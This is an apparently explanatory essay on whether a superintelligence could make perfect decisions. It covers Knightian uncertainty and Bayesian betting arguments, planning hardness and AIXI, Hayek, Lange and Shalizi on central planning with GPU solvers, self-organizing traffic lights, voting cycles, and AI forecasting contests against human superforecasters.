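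The result of averaging depends on which quantity's values the decider weights equally. If q is the chance of a breakdown each year, the average wait for one is between about 3 and 20 years. Giving equal weight to every average wait in that range, instead of to every q, lowers the average q from 0.2 to about 0.11 and raises the value of A from 4 to 6.6. The decider would choose A either way, but if B paid 5, they would choose B when weighting every q equally and A when weighting every wait equally.

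Even when the evidence doesn't fix the expected value of A, it can rule out bad options, such as an action that always pays 2, which is worse than B at every q. It can also settle the choice without exact odds. If q were between 0.05 and 0.20, A would be better throughout the range and all four rules would pick it. But with the original range, one superintelligence could choose A and another B without either making a mistake. In such cases, there may be no single decision that is *best on the information*, and so no perfect one for any intelligence to find in advance.

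### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians reject that conclusion because they think a rational decider has a single probability for every event. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti soon afterwards supported this view with an argument about betting. Suppose a decider would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if conditions break down, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. Someone could sell the decider both tickets for $1.10, and the decider would get back only $1. If the decider would sell both tickets for a total of less than $1, someone could profit by buying them. To avoid a sure loss, the decider has to set two prices that add up to $1, as probabilities add up to 1.

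A decision-maker also can't avoid choosing. Anyone who picks B acts as if q were at least 7/30, whether or not they have thought about q. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, defended the Bayesian view in a 2014 series of posts on Knightian uncertainty. He accepted that a limited reasoner may not have thought of the right hypothesis, but argued that it can allow for this in its beliefs. He also rejected maxmin as a rule for action.

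A decider who uses maxmin can also miss a sure gain. With q between 0.05 and 0.35, they value a $1 ticket on a breakdown at 5 cents and a $1 ticket against one at 65 cents. If a seller offers the first ticket for 20 cents and later the second for 70 cents, a decider who considers each offer separately refuses both. Buying both would have cost 90 cents and returned $1.

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player who can choose which colour to bet on can get known odds even from Ellsberg's unknown urn, by tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black. The chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains.

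Defenders of imprecise probability answer that buying and selling prices can differ. Someone who will pay at most 5 cents for the ticket on a breakdown, and sell it for no less than 35 cents, avoids a sure loss. Ramsey and de Finetti's conclusion follows only if the decider must take one side of every bet. Someone who expects both offers can also plan for them together and collect the 10 cents.

Chau and colleagues add that a single probability can't distinguish indifference from ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads gives heads a probability of one half, and so might someone who knows nothing about the coin. But a Bayesian can represent the difference by how much each person's probability changes with new evidence. If both see ten heads in a row, the first person's probability of heads rises to about 0.505, while the second's rises to about 0.92 if they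 started by giving equal weight to every possible bias.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, accept that Bayesian models with several layers of probabilities can represent ignorance, but object that they take too much computation. In image-recognition tests, models that used sets of probabilities or similar methods were better than several Bayesian and ensemble methods at recognizing when a picture was unlike the training data. This is a practical reason to prefer such methods today, but a weaker reason for a superintelligence to prefer them, because it could use much more computation.

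The economists John Kay and Mervyn King made a more basic objection in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. Nobody could have discussed the probability of inventing the wheel before it existed. "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel", they wrote, in a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote.

A Bayesian can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but that isn't enough to make a decision. Suppose q is 0.2, so that A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, and there is also a 10% chance of an event missing from the list. A is still better unless it would do more than 9 points worse than B in that event, which the Bayesian has to judge without knowing what the event is. Kay and King recommend asking "What is going on here?" and looking for plans that hold up under several different answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes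 a similar approach, robust decision-making, which looks for options that do acceptably in many possible futures.

The Bayesian argument is a good case for consistency, but it doesn't show that an agent's odds are well founded. Two superintelligences with the same evidence could start from different reasonable odds, act consistently and still choose differently. Each would have a best action by its own odds, but the evidence wouldn't show which of them was right.

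### Does intelligence reduce the uncertainty?

Knight expected knowledge to reduce uncertainty, and listed better prediction and greater control over the future among the ways to deal with it. He thought that only an infinite intelligence could grasp every combination of things that might affect a decision. Finite minds rely on finding properties that many things share. A superintelligence might find that a thousand past factory expansions resemble the manufacturer's in the ways that matter, and so turn an estimate into something closer to the measurable risk an insurer deals with.

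A superintelligence could also use its own forecasting record. Knight noted that people judge an estimate partly by how often the person making it has been right before. If a superintelligence had given each of 10,000 varied events a 20% chance, and 2,000 of them had happened, its next 20% estimate would have a statistical basis. But this works only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. A record of forecasts about elections and harvests might be little help in predicting the first contact between two superintelligences.

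More thought doesn't always help, either. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, asked seven language models questions without reliable odds, including one-off forecasts and moral dilemmas, and varied how long they reasoned. Longer reasoning reduced accuracy by an estimated 17 percentage points, but caused no such drop on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, uncertain in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy is also hard to score on moral dilemmas. The experiment therefore supports only the limited point that a model can waste effort, or make its answers worse, by reasoning further when it can't tell which of its arguments are reliable.

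Intelligence can also create uncertainty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) discusses systems that keep producing things an observer could not have predicted, even though the observer keeps learning. The paper describes these systems, in terms it calls somewhat imprecise, as causing Knightian uncertainty in the observer. A superintelligence that kept inventing things would make the future harder for people and rival machines to predict, even if its own forecasts improved.

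### The Knightian blind spot of machine learning

Lehman and colleagues think that present methods of machine learning are poorly suited to unforeseen events. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. The program usually tries to maximize the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same disaster now.

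Other common assumptions leave out the unexpected. Researchers usually assume that the program will work in the same kind of environment it trained in. They often divide training into separate episodes. If a robot starts each episode with fresh motors, it can learn to wear them out to finish a task slightly faster. Researchers can train for robustness by varying the environment, but only in ways they have anticipated. Even programs that "learn how to learn" usually practise on tasks that someone has chosen.

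Lehman and colleagues illustrate the danger with mushrooms. A program that has learned to judge whether mushrooms are edible by their cap size and thickness may call an unfamiliar species edible because it resembles edible ones. A sensible person would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar and a mistake could be fatal.

Lehman and colleagues contrast the "anticipate-and-train" approach of most machine learning with evolution, which they call "diversify-and-filter". Evolution produces many kinds of organism without estimating any probabilities, and those that can't cope with new conditions die out. The survivors also change the conditions that other species face, which tests those species too. Zebra mussels, for example, spread rapidly after reaching the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, although they hadn't evolved for American lakes in particular.

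The comparison makes evolution look more successful than it is, because successful invaders are easier to notice than stowaways that died. Evolved organisms can also be too closely adapted to the past. Frank (2026) notes in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* that solutions tuned to earlier challenges may fail when the environment changes. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which died out after more than 200 million years.

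The robustness also belongs mainly to the process rather than to its members. Suppose 1,000 lineages each have an independent 1% chance of surviving some shock. The chance that at least one survives is about 99.996%, but each lineage still has a 99% chance of dying out. A society deciding whether to risk a nuclear war can't make the decision 1,000 times and keep the best result. A superintelligence could test many plans in simulation, but only against events that its simulator could produce.

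Some of the paper's evidence was also bound to date quickly. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues cited failures such as self-driving cars that misunderstood traffic lights carried on a trailer, and called the weaknesses of current models a "moving target". But their argument about training assumptions doesn't depend on any one failure. They accepted that broad training data already lets language models handle many open-ended situations, and they saw nothing to stop machine learning from adopting diversify-and-filter methods. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly recommends combining optimization with an open-ended search for novelty. The blind spot is therefore a weakness of common methods and doesn't limit every possible intelligence.

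### Possibilities that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that no intelligence could list every possible use of an object. His example is a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint, prop up a window or serve as a weapon, and there seems to be no procedure for completing the list. He thinks evolution works the same way. An organ that helps an animal in one way can turn out to be useful in another, and each new use makes further ones possible. Kauffman calls the new possibilities within reach at any moment the "adjacent possible". If nobody can list them in advance, nobody can assign them probabilities, and some unawareness will always remain.

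One reply is that the list exists at the level of physics. Every use of a screwdriver is some arrangement of matter, and a bounded region of space has only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. This answers the claim that no list exists, but the list would be little help in making a decision, because it would be too long for any machine to search and wouldn't show which arrangements of atoms are useful tools.

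Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of something new without describing it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose someone records 1,000 occasions on which people used a screwdriver for something other than screws, and 40 of the uses appear only once. The chance that the next occasion will bring a new use is then about 4%. The method assumes that the next occasion comes from the same process as the others, and it doesn't show what the new use will be.

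Kauffman's argument also depends on who makes the list. A superintelligence could list many uses that people would discover only years later. But Popper's argument implies that it couldn't list its own future inventions.

How much the missing possibilities matter depends on the decision. A shop deciding how many screwdrivers to order needs to know only how many people will buy one, not what they will do with it. A government deciding whether to permit the release of a self-reproducing engineered microbe has to allow for effects nobody has thought of, because it may be unable to reverse the decision once they appear.

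## Computing the best decision for a whole society

Even a decider with a complete list of outcomes and reliable odds for each one still has to compute the best action, and that computation can be too large for any machine.

### Why exact planning is hard

Suppose a doctor is treating an infection that tests detect imperfectly. Each morning for ten days, the doctor either gives a drug or waits, and each evening a test is positive or negative. A complete plan has to cover every possible series of results, so the number of decisions it needs doubles each day, from one on the first day to 512 on the tenth, or 1,023 in all. With two options for each decision, there are 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

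Computer scientists call this planning under partial observation, because the doctor sees the test results but not the infection. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody knows of a fast method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

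Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no program can always tell whether there is a plan with more than a given chance of success. The theorem covers every possible program, so it also applies to a superintelligence.

In practice, these results are less restrictive than they sound. A planner with a deadline avoids undecidability, and so does one who values later rewards less and accepts a nearly optimal plan. If each step's reward is at most 1 and counts for 1% less than the previous step's, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the planner can ignore it.

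Hardness results also describe the worst cases, and typical problems may be much easier. No known method always finds the shortest tour of a set of cities quickly, but in 2006 a team that included William Cook found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. The doctor's problem is also easier if all that matters is whether the patient is still infected, because one number, the current probability of infection, then sums up all the past results.

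A decision-maker can also do very well without finding the best action. Chess programs beat every human player even though they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. The same hardness results apply to people, committees and markets, so they count against perfect decisions but not against a superintelligence that decides far better than people do.

### AIXI and bounded optimality

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described what an ideal agent would do if computation cost nothing. This agent, called AIXI, considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the plan π that does best on average over all these programs:

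maximize Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q)

The sum runs over the programs q. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(π, q) is the total reward plan π would earn up to some final step if q produced the world's responses. A program that is ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI takes the first action in the plan, observes what happens and calculates again.

No machine can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. Hutter also defined a version that limits the programs' length and running time. But even with a length limit of 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs to try. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified version of Pac-Man.

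AIXI can also go wrong in theory. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave badly forever. In one example, the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from a certain routine leads to a "hell" that permanently ends all reward. Suppose the routine is to do nothing, which earns 0.1 per step, while working would earn 1. If AIXI starts 99% sure that working leads to hell, it expects only 0.01 per step from working. It therefore does nothing and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

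Random experiments would correct AIXI's mistake, but in a world with real traps a single experiment could be fatal. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the result shows that even a decision-maker with unlimited computing power needs good assumptions as well as data.

Under bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard, a machine needs only to run the best program its hardware can run. The standard applies to the program as a whole rather than to each decision. Suppose one program takes three minutes to find an ambulance the fastest route, a ten-minute drive, and another immediately picks an eleven-minute route. The ambulance arrives after 13 minutes with the first program and after 11 with the second, so the second is better although its route is slower.

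A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. Finding it may be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could compute the best use of a whole society's resources. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not allocate resources efficiently, because it would have no market prices for capital goods such as machines. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand.

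Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that the main problem was getting the knowledge to the planner. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Official statistics lump together goods that differ in location and quality, so they leave out details a decision may depend on. Hayek also thought economic problems arise only because things change, and concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

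That person also needs to know how the rest of the economy is changing, and Hayek argued that prices supply this information in a very compact form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Thousands of companies then use less tin, although few know why it has become scarce. Hayek granted that such adjustments are probably never perfect.

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange returned to the debate and argued that a computer could now solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second. He compared the market to a computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic processes involve too many goods, or equations too complicated, for any computer to handle, and that planners would still need the market for those.

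### Shalizi's estimate, redone

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, estimated how long the calculation would take in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The estimate uses linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production. The planner chooses how much of each good to make, y, to

maximize v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x

Here v holds the value of each good, C the resources that each unit uses up, and x the resources available.

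A small example is a bakery with 100 kg of flour and 640 minutes of oven time. A loaf is worth €2 and takes 0.5 kg of flour and 2 minutes in the oven. A cake is worth €3 and takes 0.25 kg and 4 minutes. The best plan is 160 loaves and 80 cakes, which uses up both resources and is worth €560. The solution also gives each resource a "shadow price", the value that one more unit would add. One more kilogram of flour would add €1.33, and one more minute of oven time would add €0.67.

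For a problem with n variables and m constraints, the best guarantee that Shalizi knew of put the number of operations in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the acceptable error. If the constraints grow along with the variables, a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi assumed, generously, that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes about 1,000 years.

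That figure is now badly out of date. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models, to solve a problem slightly larger than Shalizi's in about half an hour.

| Problem | Variables | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet plan (Shalizi's estimate) | 12 billion | One computer | About 1,000 years |
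| Largest problem in a Google benchmark | 1.2 billion | Ordinary processors | 21 hours |
| The same benchmark problem | 1.2 billion | 8 GPUs | 10 minutes |
| Artificial problem of routing many goods through a network | 13.6 billion | At most 76 GPUs | 32 minutes |

Much of the gain comes from a different method. In the bakery example, a new solver starts with a guess at the plan and the shadow prices. If the plan needs more flour than the bakery has, the solver raises the price of flour, and if some flour is left over, it lowers the price. It then plans more of any product worth more than the resources it uses, and less of any product worth less. It repeats these steps until the plan and the prices settle. This is close to the trial and error that Lange wanted a planning board to carry out, except that a computer does it before production begins.

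Each step takes little computation, but experts long thought that such methods couldn't reach high accuracy. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports strong results from PDLP, the solver that most recent work builds on. Shalizi also doubted that splitting an economic plan among many processors would easily speed up the computation, because he thought this required a special structure that economic problems probably lack. In *D-PDLP* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues have since achieved substantial speed-ups by using several GPUs on standard test problems and very large real ones, without losing numerical accuracy.

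The 13.6-billion-variable problem is easier than a real plan. Each of its variables appears in only three constraints on average. If each product needed 100 inputs instead, every step would take about 33 times as long, and solving the problem would take about 18 hours instead of half an hour. If the plan also specified the day for each good, it would have 365 times as many variables. Solving it would then take 76 GPUs about nine months, or 76,000 GPUs about six and a half hours if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

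These figures assume that the number of steps stays the same, but it might not. The test problem had only about 2 million constraints, whereas a plan needs at least 12 billion, one for each good in each place. Deza and colleagues' solver also failed on one of the benchmark's eleven problems. Larger problems can be solved if they split into nearly separate parts. *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (2024) describes a solver, ECLIPSE, that has handled problems with a trillion variables for web companies. But an economy doesn't split so neatly because, as Shalizi pointed out, all production draws on the same limited supply of labour.

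Real production isn't linear either. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk has a large fixed cost however few passengers it carries, and an airline can't run a fraction of a flight. Each yes-or-no choice about whether to run a flight doubles the number of combinations, and no known method solves all problems of this kind quickly. Airlines still find good schedules, as the example of the chip's shortest tour would suggest. Shalizi added that fixed costs are also a problem for markets, because they favour monopolies.

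In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) described the difficulty as one of scale rather than principle and expected the limits of planning to widen as computers improved. They have widened much faster than his estimates, which implied a wait of half a century or more. A superintelligence could probably find a good plan for a whole economy, but only if it had the numbers to put into C, v and x.

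### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Helbing and colleagues argued that data links would keep much local information from reaching a central decider. How serious this limit is depends on the form the information takes. If each of 8 billion people sent the planner 1,000 characters of text a day, the total would be about 93 megabytes a second, which ordinary equipment can handle. Continuous video from everyone at one megabyte a second each would come to 8 million gigabytes a second. Over a year, that would exceed all the data the world created or copied in 2025. The planner would have to process much of the video locally and send on only summaries.

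Distance matters less, because a signal can travel halfway round the world through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second. That is too slow for braking a car but fast enough for ordering flour.

It is harder to get people to honestly report what they know, or to put it into words. Shalizi notes that factory managers lied to Soviet planners about their factories' resources and capacity, and that there is no good mathematical remedy. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily explain it. A shopkeeper may sense that a regular customer is about to go elsewhere but be unable to say why.

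Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn tacit knowledge into data that others can copy, and because it lets the centre process much more information. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a café chain, and whoever owns the assets has a stronger incentive to invest effort in them. If a manager's local knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

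If the knowledge can move, coordination starts to matter. Let g be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and a the share of that value, before the coordination gain, that the manager could achieve alone. With N similar managers, of whom headquarters can handle only K, central ownership is certain to be better if

g > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and a = 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 50 of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4. If AI lets it process information from all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

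Some companies centralized their decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. This evidence supports central control within companies better than central planning of an economy, because large retailers still buy at market prices and lose money if they misjudge their customers.

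Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move away from central decision-makers. A franchise's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a restaurant owner the same skills, the owner may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen but expect central control to prevail where coordination matters enough. AI could therefore make decisions more centralized or less, depending partly on who has access to it.

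The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* raises a different objection, that some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until someone tries something. Sony's market research found no demand for a cassette player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it sold well. People formed the preference only after they had seen the product, so no survey could have collected it beforehand.

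This is a good argument against planning from existing data alone. But a central planner could also launch products as experiments and see which ones people choose. It would need many experiments and a way to end the failed ones, which bankruptcy partly does in a market. The institute also argues that AI lacks the direct contact with the world that human judgement needs, but it admits that people once thought driving required too much tacit knowledge for machines.

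Acemoglu (2023) agrees that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating information as well as calculation. He adds that even a planner who could calculate everything might use that power badly. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain while millions starved.

### Self-organizing traffic lights

Helbing's favourite example of successful distributed control is a system of traffic lights that he developed with Stefan Lämmer. In their 2008 paper, the lights at each junction follow a local rule. Sensors estimate how many vehicles are coming, and the junction gives each approach a priority, roughly

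priority = vehicles that could cross ÷ time they would need, including any time to change the lights

Suppose three cars would cross from the main road in the next 15 seconds, which gives it a priority of 0.2 cars per second. Eight cars on a side road would need 16 seconds to cross, plus five for the lights to change, so the side road has a priority of 8/21, or 0.38, and gets the green light. A further rule applies when any queue grows too long, because choosing only by immediate gain can let queues elsewhere grow without limit.

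Lämmer and Helbing later simulated 13 junctions around a railway station in Dresden. Compared with the city's existing control system, their lights reduced waiting times by 56% for trams and buses, 36% for pedestrians and 9% for cars and lorries.

The local rule also needs very little computation. If each junction has four possible settings, the 13 junctions together have 67 million possible combinations at any moment and about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences over ten steps, but the local rule only compares four numbers at each junction. Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that a similar rule, which uses only the queues on roads next to each junction, keeps every queue in the network bounded whenever any controller could. The proof assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues, and it doesn't show that the rule minimizes delay.

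Later systems mix local and central control. In a pilot project at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, each junction planned its own signals and sent its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles heading their way. Travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. In 2020 Chacha Chen and colleagues centrally trained a single neural network on combined data from many junctions, then ran a copy at each of 2,510 simulated lights in Manhattan, so that each junction made its own decisions. James Ault and Guni Sharon compared several learned controllers on realistic road layouts in 2021, and junctions that learned independently often did better than those designed to coordinate.

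These results support Helbing's claim that local control can beat the central systems that cities use, but they don't show that it would beat a superintelligence. If no messages arrived late or got lost, a central controller with the same sensor data could apply Lämmer and Helbing's rule at every junction and depart from it only when it found something better. Its best performance would therefore be at least as good as the rule's. A bounded-optimal controller might well leave most decisions to local control because that saves computation.

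### The unknown goal

Both the traffic lights and the solvers need a measure of success. Helbing argues that nobody knows the right one for society as a whole. In the Edge essay, he asks whether it should be income per head or sustainability, power or peace, length of life or happiness. In an earlier essay, he wrote that no scientific method can settle the question.

The choice of values can matter more than the quality of the optimization. In the bakery example, the best plan is 160 loaves and 80 cakes if a cake is worth slightly less than €4, but 160 cakes and no bread if it is worth slightly more. A planner who values cakes at €4.01 when their true value is €3.99 will therefore stop baking bread, even if the calculation is perfect. The loss is tiny in that case, but if the true value is €3, the all-cake plan is worth €480 instead of €560. It also leaves the town without bread, which matters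 if the values in the calculation omit people's need for a basic food.

People could try to choose the goal by voting, but majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three citizens rank growth, clean air and leisure:

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Growth | Clean air | Leisure |
| B | Clean air | Leisure | Growth |
| C | Leisure | Growth | Clean air |

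Two of the three prefer growth to clean air, two prefer clean air to leisure, and two prefer leisure to growth. Whichever goal the planner picks, a majority would prefer another. More intelligence can't remove this cycle, because the planner already knows everyone's ranking.

Shalizi adds that citizens couldn't state their preferences over billions of goods even if they agreed. They could vote on a summary of the plan, but whoever filled in the details would still be choosing between people's interests. A dictator would have the same problem, since no single person has real preferences about every product in every town. A superintelligence could ask people far more questions than a planning office could and predict many of their answers. But people often don't know what they want until they have it, and their wishes may change in response to the plan.

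Distributing control through a market also gives some people's wishes more weight than others', because a market responds only to demand backed by money. Shalizi points out that it can let poor people starve while food goes to richer buyers. Leaving decisions to a market is therefore also a choice of goal, even if nobody has written it down.

Some choices don't require a complete goal. The simulated traffic lights in Dresden reduced waiting for trams, cars and pedestrians, so no one had to decide whose time mattered most. But if another system saved pedestrians ten more seconds and made drivers wait five seconds longer, a planner would have to decide how much each group's time matters. All three meanings of a perfect decision, whether judged in hindsight, given the available information or given the available computing power, assume that someone has already made such comparisons.

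## How well AI systems now forecast, and whether they are near a ceiling

A planner with a settled goal would still need to forecast elections, wars, prices and laws. People do this by reading the news, looking up how often similar things have happened and using their judgement. Language models can now do the same, and several contests compare them with the best human forecasters.

### How to score a probability

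The usual measure is the Brier score, which some of the weather studies also used. It is the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average score is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Even then, their average score is q(1 − q), which is the irreducible error for a yes-or-no question. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21.

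A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone isn't enough. For example, two forecasters answer the same ten questions, and three of the ten events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| B | 60% for five, including the three that happen, and 0% for the rest | 0.12 |

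Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is much better at telling the events apart. No one could tell from A's record alone that forecasts as good as B's were possible.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a different rule to compare two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score about −9.5. This rule punishes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, because the penalty has no limit as a forecast for the actual outcome approaches 0%.

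### Keeping the answers out

A model may have learned about past events in training, so the safest test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, as Metaculus (2026) does in its FutureEval contests. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organisers also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which had 90 minutes to answer each question.

Developers also run backtests, in which a model forecasts a past event using only material from before it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) points out that a developer can wipe a bot's memory and repeat the same questions as often as needed, which is impossible with a person. But a single web page updated after the event can reveal the answer.

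Prediction markets, where people bet on events, create a different problem. Their prices are already good forecasts, so a model that can see a price may score well by copying it.

### The contests of 2026

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* still found that the leading models forecast worse than superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A bot that Metaculus built on a single general-purpose model came 37th of 551 in its Summer 2025 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

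In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, the first time they had taken the top two places, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on his bot, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. That could mean a good forecasting bot is now easy to build, or that luck decides much of the order among the leaders. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

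FutureEval is a stricter comparison because it takes ten bots, chosen by their scores on separate questions, and compares their average forecast with the forecasts of ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
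|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 99.7% as much. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

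Some conditions favoured the professionals, who in the spring had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. They did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal.

AI systems also roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

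The human forecasts in that comparison were two years old. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had made them in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The institute acknowledged that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

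Good Judgment also suspected the top systems of relying on market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much the entries added to those prices. On market questions, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. That price was hard to beat because the one in the entrants' instructions was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

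ForecastBench's own simple models did much better with the market price than without it. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. These two came closest to beating the market, so Cassi's high rank probably reflects more than copying.

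### Topics and time horizons

AI systems seem to forecast best where numerical data is plentiful. In the spring FutureEval contest, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions, such as the price of petrol, but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, with nine multiple-choice questions. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander judged in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that bots were slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. A bot from the start-up Preseen had beaten every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions.

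Plentiful data may not be enough to beat the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market at predicting decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market, partly by putting the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 100% forecast would have received the worst possible score if it hadn't.

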